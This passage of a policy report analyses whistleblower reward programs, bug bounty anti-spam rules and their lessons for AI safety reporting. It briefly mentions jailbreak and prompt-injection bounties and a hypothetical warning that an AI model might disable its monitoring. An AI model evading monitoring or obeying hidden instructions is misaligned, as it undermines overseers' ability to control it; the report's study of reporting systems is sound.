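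In 2020, the SEC adopted a bar for filing frivolous applications. In September 2021, it barred two people who had each filed hundreds of them and ignored repeated warnings to stop (SEC, 2021).

These penalties are much milder than the economic models' rule of thumb, which sets the penalty for a failed report equal to the reward. A whistleblower who hopes for a $2 million reward but makes an honest mistake faces no penalty under the SEC's rules, though they may still suffer retaliation at work.

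### Two people and 12,000 tips

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, or 44 percent, averaging about 16 tips each per day.

The same two people had sent more than 14,000 tips the year before. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields, puts their total for fiscal 2023 at about 7,000. The table combines these approximate figures.

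| Fiscal year | Tips from the two people | Tips from everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 18,000 |
| 2024 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| 2025 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |

The total number of tips rose by 39 percent in 2024 because of two people, while everyone else sent about as many as before. In 2025 the total rose by only 8 percent, although tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. The total alone was therefore misleading in both years, and a program that raised its penalties in response to the 2024 surge would have frightened thousands of ordinary reporters.

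The same problem affects evidence in favor of rewards. *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024), a study of reward programs written for the British think tank Royal United Services Institute, cites the growth in SEC tips from 12,322 in fiscal 2022 to 18,354 in fiscal 2023 as a sign that rewards bring in more information. The two prolific senders could account for that entire increase.

The SEC has not said that their tips were false, and a few of the tips may have been useful. Its permanent bar applies only to award applications, so it would not stop them from sending more tips. Someone who wants money would have little reason to continue after a bar, but someone driven by a grudge or a fixed belief could carry on as before.

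A tip line should stay open to everyone because even a person with a long record of worthless tips may one day see a real fraud. Somebody has to sort the tips, but a program can reduce that work without penalizing anyone, for example by grouping each sender's tips and reviewing them together.

People also write to regulators for reasons other than rewards. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Only about half were whistleblower tips.

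### Why denials don't measure falsehood

In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, denied awards to 275 and barred five. Most of the SEC's reasons for denial have nothing to do with whether a report was true, so the 275 denials are not a count of false reports. Some applicants came forward only after investigators had questioned them. Others had no original information, or sent tips that the investigators never used.

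A person can therefore report fraud accurately and still be denied an award. Suppose two employees report the same fake invoices, and investigators build their case entirely on the first employee's documents. The second employee was right but would probably be denied.

The number of people who received awards is also a poor measure of how many tips were true. Comparing those 48 people with the 27,000 tips is misleading because most of the awards were for information the SEC had received years earlier. Many true tips also concern small frauds, or frauds that another agency handles, and could never lead to $1 million in sanctions.

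The five bars show only the minimum amount of abuse. A person has to apply for an award before the SEC can consider barring them, so the figure leaves out anyone who sends false tips and never asks for money. The SEC publishes no statistic on the share of tips that are false, and it would struggle to produce one because it would have to investigate thousands of weak tips to learn whether they were true.

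The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), a post for a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Smoak calls the SEC's annual report, published on November 16, 2026, thin on details and thinks the agency has become stingier despite the higher total.

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* by Whistleblower Network News, an outlet that favors rewards. By August, the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people, and the outlet calculated that three of them received nearly 90 percent of the money. An employee deciding whether to report can't learn much from an average award when a few payments dominate it.

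### What the False Claims Act adds

The False Claims Act covers fraud against the federal government, such as a hospital billing it for treatment nobody received. Under this law, whistleblowers file a lawsuit on the government's behalf, and the Department of Justice investigates in secret before deciding whether to take over the case. A successful whistleblower generally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

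A whistleblower who loses does not normally have to pay the other side's lawyers. A court can order payment only if the government stayed out of the case, the defendant won, and the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. The law therefore works much like a margin rule, and an honest whistleblower with a plausible case avoids the risk that Florida's loser-pays rule created.

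#### Evidence on the quality of lawsuits

In a Harvard Business School study of employee whistleblowers under the act, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested whether rewards mainly attract worthless lawsuits. As Lockhart recounts, they found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, that the Justice Department investigated these for longer, and that they were more likely to end in a settlement. If larger rewards had mainly attracted worthless lawsuits, investigators should have abandoned the cases quickly.

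This is some of the best evidence that rewards need not lower the quality of reports, but the study relies on indirect signs that a report was true, such as a long investigation or a settlement. An investigation may take a long time because the case is confusing rather than serious, and innocent companies sometimes settle. Suppose a falsely accused company has a 10 percent chance of losing $30 million at trial and would spend $2 million on lawyers. Fighting the case would cost it $5 million on average, so it would gain by settling for $4 million.

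The same researchers found that 42 percent of more than 1,000 whistleblowers changed industries after reporting. The risk to their careers gave them a strong reason not to file a claim casually, regardless of the rules on frivolous suits, but an outsider with no career in the industry has less to lose.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who exposed frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, and 14 percent in other industries. Health care also differs in other ways, such as its detailed billing records, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

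The comparison also shows little about false accusations, because it starts from frauds that came to light. If 100 frauds are exposed in an industry and employees reveal 41 of them, the figure is 41 percent however many false accusations employees also made. The researchers excluded weak lawsuits, such as those that courts dismissed, which makes sense in a study of fraud but removes many of the cases that a study of false reports would need.

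Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, single out another study as especially rigorous. Jetson Leder-Luis matched whistleblower lawsuits with claims to Medicare, the US health program for older people, from 1999 to 2016, and measured how spending changed after large cases. This is a good way to test whether successful whistleblowers deter fraud, but the cases he studied in most detail were large ones that ended in settlements, so they can't show how often whistleblowers are wrong.

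Deterrence provides indirect evidence about false reports, because successful false reports weaken it. Lockhart cites a 2022 study by Berger and Lee, which found that accounting fraud at large companies became 12 to 22 percent less likely after the SEC and the federal commodities regulator introduced rewards. Such a decline would be surprising if false reports had overwhelmed those agencies, but they could still have received many false reports and managed to ignore them.

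### Laboratory experiments

Laboratory experiments solve the main problem with data from real programs, because the researchers know who is lying. But most experiments on whistleblowing have tested whether rewards deter crime. Nyreröd and Spagnolo describe an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues in which rewards made people much less likely to form cartels, and another by Breuer in which payments increased reports of tax evasion. Abbink and Wu found that rewards strongly deterred illegal deals between people who met once, but were much less effective when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly.

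Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, studied false reports in an experiment on protection from dismissal, with no cash reward. Participants acted as employers, employees and prosecutors. Employers could break the rules and dismiss employees, and employees could report misconduct whether or not it had happened. Employees with low productivity had a particular reason to lie, because a report could protect a job they were otherwise likely to lose.

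The researchers compared easy protection, which an employee could get based on a belief, with stricter protection that depended on facts. Easy protection produced more true reports and more false ones. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent for employers. Stricter protection reduced these problems.

More true reports can lead to less enforcement. For example, suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and uncovering real misconduct is worth $50,000. Prosecutors would then investigate only if more than 40 percent of reports were true.

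| Protection | True reports | False reports | Share true | Do prosecutors investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 20 | 60% | Yes |
| Easy | 40 | 70 | 36% | No |

Making protection easy to get brings in ten more true reports, but prosecutors now ignore all 40 true reports. Better triage could prevent this. If prosecutors could easily discard half of the false reports, 53 percent of the remaining reports would be true and worth investigating.

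AI labs could face the same problem even without paying rewards. An employee who expects a bad performance review could file a safety report to make dismissal harder. The proposal to presume that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation would strengthen that incentive, but it would also help honest employees whose managers hide their motives. Requiring reasonable grounds for the report limits the abuse.

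Participants in a laboratory experiment usually risk a few dollars, and nobody they know will find out what they did, whereas a real whistleblower may have to accuse a colleague and may lose a career. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the direction of these effects than about how many employees would lie.

### Are false reports rare?

In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), Britain's financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), looked at the American programs and advised Parliament against copying them. They doubted that rewards would increase the number or quality of disclosures. They also feared malicious reports and employees who might lure colleagues into crime in order to report them, according to IR Magazine's *UK regulators recommend against creating whistleblower rewards program*.

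UK financial regulators had little experience to draw on when they ruled out paying whistleblowers. Pinsent Masons' *UK financial services regulators rule out payments for whistleblowers* reported that the United States had paid "no more than a handful" of whistleblowers under its new regime at the time. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, objected in its *Letter to Bank of England* (2018) that the regulators' note contained misleading information and was holding back good laws.

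Later evidence has weakened the regulators' case on quality. Nyreröd and Spagnolo conclude that the common fears about rewards, including a rush of claims without merit, have been overstated. Spagnolo also co-wrote the model in which rewards without a penalty can attract liars, so he had taken the danger seriously. Lockhart reaches a similar conclusion, provided there are safeguards. She interviewed six current and former officials from North American agencies, who accepted that rewards inevitably bring in information of mixed quality. One Canadian official said the best whistleblowers were well worth the effort of handling the rest.

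Some British officials have changed their minds about paying whistleblowers. According to the law firm Ashurst, the head of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, backed the idea at the launch of Lockhart's study in December 2024.

#### Falsehoods that nobody detects

Officials who run a program can describe only the lies they caught. In the earlier example, reviewers upheld 10 percent of false reports, so if liars sent 100 reports, ten would be counted as good tips. Reviewers would reject the other 90, but those would look the same as honest mistakes unless reviewers could prove intent, so the official count of lies might be zero.

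Lockhart cites a National Whistleblower Center study that found no entrapment in more than 10,000 cases. This evidence is limited because the center campaigns for rewards, and because someone who successfully trapped a colleague would appear in the records as an ordinary whistleblower. Still, defendants have a strong incentive to expose entrapment, so if it were frequent, at least a few cases would probably be known.

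The available evidence shows only that large rewards have not stopped American agencies from finding and using good reports. The share of the other reports that are lies is unknown and could be 5 percent or 50 percent.

#### Lawyers as a filter

Lawyers reject many weak cases before an agency sees them. They often work for a share of the award, so they lose money on a case that fails. Lockhart notes that a guaranteed minimum percentage helps whistleblowers find a lawyer, because both can estimate what a successful case would pay.

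This filter selects cases by their expected value, so it can reject true reports and accept doubtful ones. Suppose a lawyer must do $200,000 worth of work on a case and takes 40 percent of the award, which is 20 percent of the fine. A true report with a 70 percent chance of leading to a $2 million fine would bring the lawyer $112,000 on average, so the lawyer turns it down. A doubtful report with a 10 percent chance of a $50 million fine would bring in $400,000, so the lawyer accepts it.

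Some programs also screen reports more strictly than others. Whistleblowers generally need a lawyer to bring a False Claims Act case. The SEC requires one only from people who want to stay anonymous and still claim an award, and anyone else can submit a tip directly. The reassuring evidence about the quality of False Claims Act cases may therefore not apply to an agency or AI lab that takes reports through an open online form.

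#### Long waits as a penalty

A whistleblower may wait years for a reward. The SEC's record $279 million payment in 2023 reportedly related to a 2019 settlement, and the investigation before a settlement also takes time. Even a whistleblower who is granted an award may receive nothing at first, as in one fiscal 2025 case where the SEC had not yet collected any money.

Delay makes a reward worth less to the reporter, while any retaliation starts immediately. A reporter who would accept $10,000 today instead of $11,000 in a year would value a $10,000 reward that arrives after seven years at only about $5,130 today. If this reporter is honest, has a 70 percent chance of winning the reward and loses $4,000 to retaliation, they would gain $3,000 on average from a prompt reward but lose about $400 on average if it took seven years.

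Delaying rewards also penalizes honest reporters more than liars. It cuts the average value of the reward by about $3,400 for this honest reporter, but by only $490 for a liar with a 10 percent chance of success, because the liar was unlikely to receive the money anyway. Slow rewards may reduce the number of people who send false reports, but the program will lose honest people first.

Whistleblowers can also lose money for reporting too slowly. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably. Agencies want to stop fraud early, but people may need time to gather evidence or plan for losing their job, according to the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower group cited by Lockhart. A safety program that penalizes careless reports should be especially wary of penalizing late ones, because an evaluator who spends two more weeks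 rerunning her tests is taking the care the program requires.

### AI reports without a fine

The SEC funds its whistleblower awards with sanctions paid by lawbreakers, so the awards depend on enforcement. Its enforcement cases fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and led to orders for about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Even so, the SEC has far more money for awards than most AI regulators would.

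Many dangerous AI behaviors break no law and lead to no fine. Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, says rewards make sense only where authorities impose and collect substantial fines. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which does not exceed the SEC's threshold for a reward. A 30 percent reward would be $300,000, a little over half the median annual pay for an engineer at Anthropic.

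Small rewards may fail to attract insiders. In 2002, South Korea offered about $19,000 for reports of cartels, and it received fewer than ten in the program's first four years. By 2012 it had raised the maximum to $2.8 million. Lockhart cites scholars who consider that increase an important reason the country became one of the most active in punishing cartels.

A government could pay AI whistleblowers from a separate budget, but it would have to secure the money in advance. When Congress created a reward program for reports of money laundering, it made payments depend on annual funding and set no minimum award. Nyreröd and Spagnolo warned that this could make the program much less effective, and Congress added a dedicated fund and a 10 percent minimum in 2022.

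AI companies could finance such a fund through a flat fee. If five large developers each paid $2 million a year, the fund could make 20 awards of $500,000 annually. A developer's fee would not depend on how many of its employees' reports succeeded, so it would not save money by having them rejected.

A fine provides money for a reward and some assurance that the accusation has survived a challenge, since the SEC pays only after a court judgment, an order or a settlement. A warning that a model might disable its monitoring would usually produce none of these, so someone would have to decide whether the warning deserved $500,000. Since the developer has a conflict of interest, an independent panel could make that decision, using the evidence available when the employee reported.

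Without a large reward, lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds would also have little reason to check cases. The advisory body that Beri and Baker suggest could do some of this checking by helping employees test their evidence before they file. It would need to be free and have no stake in the outcome, so that it could help employees whose warnings are well supported but will never lead to a fine.

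## Deposits, submission limits and bans in bug bounty programs

Many bug bounty programs now penalize testers whose reports are rejected, while the SEC penalizes almost no one for sending a wrong tip. Between 2023 and 2026, these programs introduced deposits, submission limits and bans, mostly in response to a surge in reports written with AI.

### How the flood changed

By May 2026, curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, was receiving more than one security report a day. That was four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure*, by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from somewhat more than 15 percent before 2025 to less than 5 percent in 2025. Stenberg blamed fabricated AI reports, known as slop, and testers whom AI tools had misled in less obvious ways.

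The queue of reports at Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounty programs for companies, grew by 334 percent in three weeks around March 2026. Bugcrowd traced many of the reports to novices who let AI agents file unchecked findings, and others to automated systems that sent slight variations on a template. Some came from security firms training AI models. These firms sent weak reports from several accounts and used the reviewers' verdicts to teach their models what counts as valid. Even a rejection is useful to such a firm, so withholding the bounty does little to deter it.

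Bugcrowd explained in a later post that AI had made convincing reports easy to write but left them hard to check. Suppose a report costs $2 to generate and has a 0.5 percent chance of earning a $5,000 bounty. The sender makes an average of $23 per report, while reviewers have to check about 200 reports to find one real flaw.

Valid reports have increased too. The Financial Times (2026) reported that HackerOne's submissions rose by 76 percent in the year to March 2026 while the valid share stayed at 25 percent, so valid and invalid reports each rose by about 76 percent.

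At curl, the worthless reports mostly disappeared. By April 2026 the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 percent (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). The new problem was the many accurate reports of minor flaws. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found only one completely wrong, so a penalty for wrong reports would hardly have reduced that workload.

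A ban on AI-written reports would not suit curl, because every report it received in the preceding few months had involved AI. Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its open-source reward program in March 2026, according to an InfoWorld story quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Bugcrowd advises against such bans because nobody can reliably identify AI-written reports and some of the best research uses AI.

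### Deposits

Some bounties on Cantina, a platform for security reviews of blockchain software, require a deposit with each report, such as $10 or $100. Cantina returns the deposit if the report is valid, out of scope or rejected for ordinary reasons, but keeps it if the report is low-effort or AI-generated. Under an earlier version of the rules, *Deposits for bounty submissions*, testers also lost the deposit if they exaggerated a flaw's severity.

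A deposit that is forfeited only when reviewers judge a failed report low-effort works like a negligence rule with a small penalty, so spammers pay most of the penalties. Suppose the bounty is $5,000 and reviewers recognize 90 percent of failed bulk reports as low-effort. A bulk report with a 0.5 percent chance of success earns $25 on average and loses about $90 of a $100 deposit. With a $10 deposit, it loses only about $9, so sending it is still profitable. A careful tester whose reports fail 60 percent of the time, and whose failures are mistaken for low-effort work 5 percent of the time, loses an average of $3 per report on a $100 deposit.

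Deposits are less effective against careless people who have a better chance of winning a bounty. Someone with a 10 percent chance of the same bounty would win $500 per report on average. If reviewers recognize 70 percent of that person's failed reports as careless, only a deposit of about $800 or more would deter them. Many newcomers could not spare that much, even for a few weeks.

Under a literal reading of Cantina's wording, a tester could also lose a deposit after thoroughly checking an AI-assisted finding that turned out to be wrong. A penalty for exaggeration is harder to apply fairly to AI dangers than to software bugs, because people often disagree about how severe an AI danger is. For example, an evaluator could lose her deposit for rating a disabled logging tool as critical when the reviewers considered it minor.

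In 2025, readers of Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* suggested that curl charge reporters a refundable fee. Stenberg decided against it because international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

### Limits on newcomers and low scorers

Immunefi, another blockchain bounty platform, allows a newly registered tester one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns a payment, according to Oyama and colleagues. An honest newcomer rarely has more than one finding a day, so the cap rarely restricts them. A spammer with 50 accounts could still send 50 reports a day, so the cap works only if the platform can tell who owns each account.

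Other limits depend on a tester's record. Code4rena, which organizes security contests, scores testers on their history of valid reports and sets stricter limits for low scorers. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, received more than 30 reports in about a month around the end of 2025. It then began requiring a HackerOne "Signal" score of at least 1.0 (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026).

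Signal is a tester's average number of reputation points per report. A resolved report earns 7 points and one marked "not applicable" loses 5, so a tester with equal numbers of each has a Signal of 1.0. A careful tester with 40 percent of reports resolved and the rest marked "not applicable" would average −0.2 and fail the test. If reviewers instead marked the unsuccessful reports "informative", which deducts no points, the same tester would average 2.8 and pass. A reviewer's choice of label can therefore determine whether an honest tester may report again.

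In February 2026 Node.js stopped accepting HackerOne reports from newcomers with no Signal score. They can still contact the project's security team through Slack, a messaging service, and so can people with low scores, according to Node.js' *Security Reporting*. Having to use Slack is a small obstacle for someone reporting one serious flaw but a large one for someone submitting hundreds of automated reports. Node.js later stopped paying for reports because its outside funding ended, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

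GitHub also introduced a Signal requirement in 2026, but newcomers can send up to four reports before they have to meet it. If 40 percent of a careful newcomer's reports succeed, there is a 13 percent chance that the first four all fail. If the flaws are hard to prove and only 15 percent succeed, the chance is 52 percent.

Newcomers also earn less. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) lists rewards for a high-severity flaw of $5,000 in the public program and $20,000 in a new invitation-only program. Two such flaws are enough to qualify for the second program, and a newcomer would receive $10,000 for them, $30,000 less than a member would. That difference is much larger than any of Cantina's example deposits, but a newcomer who reports a real flaw still gains money, and one who is wrong pays nothing.

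Since July 2023, Sherlock, another blockchain security platform, has withheld payouts from testers who have too few valid reports or whose valid reports make up too small a share of their submissions. A newcomer could therefore find a real flaw and receive nothing. The rule can also affect experts who work on problems that are hard to prove, since their share of valid reports may be low.

A tester's poor record may also influence how reviewers judge their next report. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2025) compared similar HackerOne reports that had different outcomes and found that testers with higher reputations tended to do better. Those testers may have supplied better evidence that the comparison missed. But if reviewers favor them for their reputations, one unlucky rejection could lower a tester's score and make another rejection more likely.

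### Demands for proof and bans

Since May 2026, GitHub has required a working demonstration of each flaw. GitHub's *Raising the bar* classes a report as incomplete if it only describes what a flaw could lead to. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) also requires better reports for the Firefox browser, but changes the reporting process little so that experienced testers can carry on as before.

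Building a demonstration takes work for everyone, including experts. Stenberg reports that AI tools can often build one from a prompt or two, so it may now take spammers less work than GitHub would like. A demonstration still saves reviewers time if a computer can run it before a person reads the report.

Some real flaws are dangerous or illegal to demonstrate. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys. Reviewers closed the reports without a bounty because they wanted proof of exploitation, and GitGuardian could have provided it only by carrying out an attack. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus has the same problem, since nobody should have to make the virus to prove that the instructions work.

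Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts that send masses of weak reports in the hope that a few will pay, though the account owners can appeal if they verify their identity. After ten invalid reports in a row, Bugcrowd reviews an account and may suspend it for 30 days if the reports came from AI or automation without enough checking. That condition protects careful testers, who can also send many invalid reports in a row. If 15 percent of a tester's reports are valid, any given ten in a row have a 20 percent chance of all being invalid.

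In May 2026, Bugcrowd announced in a follow-up post that it was limiting how many unresolved reports a low-scoring account can have and requiring an identity check from everyone who enters a managed bounty. The post's summary mentions bans for ten or more invalid reports but omits that they must be consecutive. A careful tester who succeeds 40 percent of the time would reach ten failures after about 17 reports, so this wording could frighten people the detailed policy protects. Identity checks also deter people who need anonymity, such as an employee reporting a flaw in their own company's product. Bugcrowd still lets them use its unpaid disclosure programs without verification.

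### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl ended its bounty on January 31, 2026. Since 2019 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. Skilled testers lost that income, whereas spammers lost only a small chance of it. Stenberg also promised to keep banning and publicly ridiculing people who submitted slop.

Reports to curl fell sharply in February, but by April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and were much better. The end of the bounty may explain the initial drop, but curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, then moved it back in March, and AI tools were improving. Many people will report flaws in a famous project for free, but the figures don't show whether the experts who used to earn bounties were among them.

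The table shows who bears the cost of each program's rule.

| Rule | Spammers | Newcomers | Established experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantina's deposit | Lose most deposits | Need cash in advance | Lose little if reviewers are fair |
| Immunefi's daily cap | Need many accounts | Little cost if honest | None |
| Code4rena's and Node.js's record requirements | Lose access as their scores fall | Face limits or a slower route | Little, unless many reports fail |
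| Sherlock's withheld payouts | Receive no money | May work unpaid at first | Lose pay if too few reports are valid |
| GitHub's working demonstration | Less than before, thanks to AI | Extra work | Extra work on every report |
| Bugcrowd's bans and identity checks | Lose accounts | Lose anonymity | Lose anonymity |
| curl's ending of its bounty | Lose a small chance of money | Lose possible income | Lose the most income |

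### A model of what the rules cost a company

The model by Oyama and colleagues can show when deposits, submission limits and bans benefit the vendor, the company whose software is being tested. It combines these rules into a single burden of taking part, called friction, which falls on testers but not on criminals.

First, the vendor posts a bounty. Expert testers then join until the expected profit of one more would no longer cover the friction. Finally, the experts race against criminals to find the same severe bugs. With n experts and m criminals, an expert's chance of being first is:

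w = (n + m − 1)·α / {(n + m)·[(n − 1)·α + m·μ]}

Here α is each expert's effort and μ is each criminal's. An expert's expected profit before friction is:

K·w·(b + r) − ½·c·α²

K is the chance that a severe bug remains in the released software, b is the bounty, r is the value of the reputation gained and c measures how costly effort is. When experts choose the effort that suits them best, their profit works out to exactly ½·c·α². Since they join until that profit equals the friction, φ, each one's effort is:

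α = √(2φ/c)

Higher friction makes each remaining expert work harder, but in the base case so many experts leave that total expert effort falls by 60 percent.

| | Low friction | High friction |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.1285 | 0.1750 |
| Experts | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total expert effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Damage from criminals | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Bounties paid | 4.5 | 2.1 |
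| Vendor's cost if triage is free | 13.1 | 14.3 |

The friction saves the vendor about 2.4 units on bounties but adds about 3.6 units of damage, for a net loss of 1.18 units before triage costs. If triage isn't free, the vendor also saves money by receiving fewer reports. In the model, triage costs β per unit of expert effort, and the friction reduces total effort by about 5.57 units. The vendor therefore breaks even when 5.57β = 1.18, or β is about 0.211. Above that level, the friction saves the vendor money.

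The break-even point is higher for vendors that lose more from each successful attack. It falls to 0.118 if the loss is 10 units instead of 30, and rises to 0.849 if the loss is 100, though in that case the higher friction drives out all the experts.

These results assume that the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. In the base case, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty gains nothing from the friction, because it can reduce the number of testers by offering less.

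The model omits worthless reports, and including them could change whether the higher friction hurts the vendor. With a triage burden of 0.1, the higher friction leaves the vendor about 0.62 units worse off. If the friction also prevented more than 0.62 units' worth of work on spam, the vendor would be better off overall.

The result also depends on the illustrative numbers. In the base case, criminals find more than half of the severe bugs first, whereas in practice they exploit only a few percent of published vulnerabilities. If criminals instead find between 5 and 50 percent of severe bugs first, the break-even burden falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. Experts and criminals may also look for different bugs, in which case losing experts would do less harm. The model is therefore better evidence that friction can backfire than that it does at any particular company.

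A filter that stopped only invalid reports would avoid this harm, but accurate filters are hard to build. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5, a 2025 model, to judge HackerOne reports. It rejected about 28 percent of the invalid reports and about 9 percent of the valid ones. A filter with those rates would remove about 206 invalid reports and 22 valid ones from a batch of 1,000 in which 250 were valid. Newer models may do better.

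### What bug hunters complain about

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked testers what attracts them and what puts them off. In one survey, 56 testers listed what mattered to them. In a second, 159 rated the resulting 54 factors. The researchers also interviewed 24 people.

Testers' most serious complaints were about communication, including slow responses, disagreements over how companies graded their reports, and the way platforms settled disputes. Penalizing failed reports raises the stakes of those disputes. Immunefi, for example, lets testers contest a closed report only by requesting mediation, so a tester who loses points or money depends on a process that many testers already distrust.

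Money and the chance to learn were the main attractions, and reputation was among the least important, so taking away reputation points may have little effect on its own. It matters more when reporters need enough points to submit reports, as they do at Node.js.

The survey also suggests that anti-spam rules could help honest testers if they shorten the queue, since slow answers were one of the testers' main complaints. But the researchers started collecting responses in 2019, before the flood of AI-generated reports. They also recruited many participants from among people with recent public reports, so testers who had already given up were probably underrepresented.

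### Britain's tribunal fees

From July 2013, workers in Britain had to pay to take an employer to an employment tribunal, a court for workplace disputes, regardless of the merit of their claim. A claim that went to a hearing cost £390 if it was simple, such as one for unpaid wages, and £1,200 if it was for unfair dismissal, discrimination or retaliation against a whistleblower. Workers with little money could apply for a reduction, and a tribunal could order a losing employer to reimburse the fee.

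Ministry of Justice statistics show that claims by individuals fell from about 13,500 a quarter to about 4,500 after the fees began. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the Supreme Court noted that official figures also showed a consistently lower success rate. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the success rate should have risen. The court ruled the fees unlawful, and within a year the number of individual claims had more than doubled.

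One likely reason is that the fees deterred small claims more than weak ones. Suppose a worker is owed £500 in wages and would get the £390 fee back after winning. Ignoring other costs, the claim is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 44 percent. Someone who pays £1,200 to bring a £20,000 dismissal claim needs a chance of only about 6 percent. The fees would therefore deter the wage claim if it had a 40 percent chance of success, but not the dismissal claim if it had a 10 percent chance.

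Claimants who won could not count on getting their money back. A 2013 government study found that only about half had received their full award. If the worker with the wage claim would receive the £500 after winning but never recover the fee, they would need a 78 percent chance of success to break even on average.

The success rate is an imperfect measure of merit because many disputes settle. From 2014 workers also had to contact a free conciliation service before they could file, which may have resolved some strong cases early. But the fees did keep some people out. A 2017 government review estimated that 3,000 to 8,000 people who had failed to settle through conciliation didn't go to a tribunal and said they couldn't afford to.

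Florida's loser-pays rule seems to have filtered out weak cases better than Britain's fees did, perhaps because who paid depended on the result and strong cases became more profitable. Cantina's deposit avoids the worst feature of Britain's fees because honest testers get it back even when they are wrong. A nonrefundable fee would be especially harmful for unpaid safety reports, because every reporter would lose money.

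### Bounties for AI safety flaws

AI labs have often controlled the number of reports by choosing who can take part. In May 2025 Anthropic offered selected testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first tester who used a single prompt to get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Testers had to apply to OpenAI and, if accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement.

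Under these terms, a tester who fails loses only time. The terms mainly disadvantage newcomers who can't get in and researchers who want to publish their findings. When the prize goes only to the first finder, someone who independently finds the same jailbreak a day later may also receive nothing.

OpenAI opened a broader safety bounty to the public in March 2026. It covers attacks in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, and at launch it required such an attack to work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easy to check, but it excludes some serious flaws. An attack that works 5 percent of the time would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once against 100 users. The evaluator's logging failure occurred in 1.5 percent of her runs, so a similar threshold would exclude it too.

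Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, offered up to $30,000 but excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says, which Google asked users to report through the product. In its main bounty program, Google adjusts rewards partly for report quality, as Wang and colleagues describe. Paying less for a real but poorly documented flaw encourages testers to check their work without penalizing anyone for being wrong.

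General anti-spam rules can also affect people who test AI systems. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* lists OpenAI among Bugcrowd's clients, so testers who report to OpenAI through Bugcrowd may face its identity checks and suspensions. GitHub generally holds users responsible for hidden instructions in content they chose to give an AI tool. A tester who misunderstands this policy could lose reputation points for reporting a real weakness.

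### Matching the rule to the report

The best rule depends on how many reports a person sends. With a $100 deposit, someone who sends 500 careless reports a year could lose about $45,000, while an evaluator who files one serious warning in her career would have to give up $100 until reviewers decided. A limit of five reports per person per year would block 495 of the careless reports and wouldn't affect the evaluator. Limits therefore work best against low-effort bulk reports, provided that one person can't open many accounts. Small refundable deposits can help when bounties attract people looking for money.

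Track-record requirements work poorly for rare warnings because the evaluator has no track record. Someone who submits reports in bulk might be able to build one from trivial but valid findings. Requiring a working demonstration suits flaws that a computer can reproduce in minutes, such as most jailbreaks, but not behavior that is rare or too dangerous to repeat.

A lab could therefore keep a separate route for serious warnings, with no deposit, minimum score or required demonstration. Some people would call everything serious to use it. At curl, reviewers could quickly tell that more than 90 percent of submissions were below high severity, and testers almost never understated a flaw. A limit of two urgent reports per person per year would contain the exaggeration. The SEC's two most prolific tipsters together sent 12,000 tips in fiscal 2025. Under this limit, they could have sent four as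 urgent, and the rest would have gone to the ordinary queue. For employees who need anonymity, an outside body could check their identity and enforce the limit without telling the lab who they are.

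## Forgiving mistakes after the report

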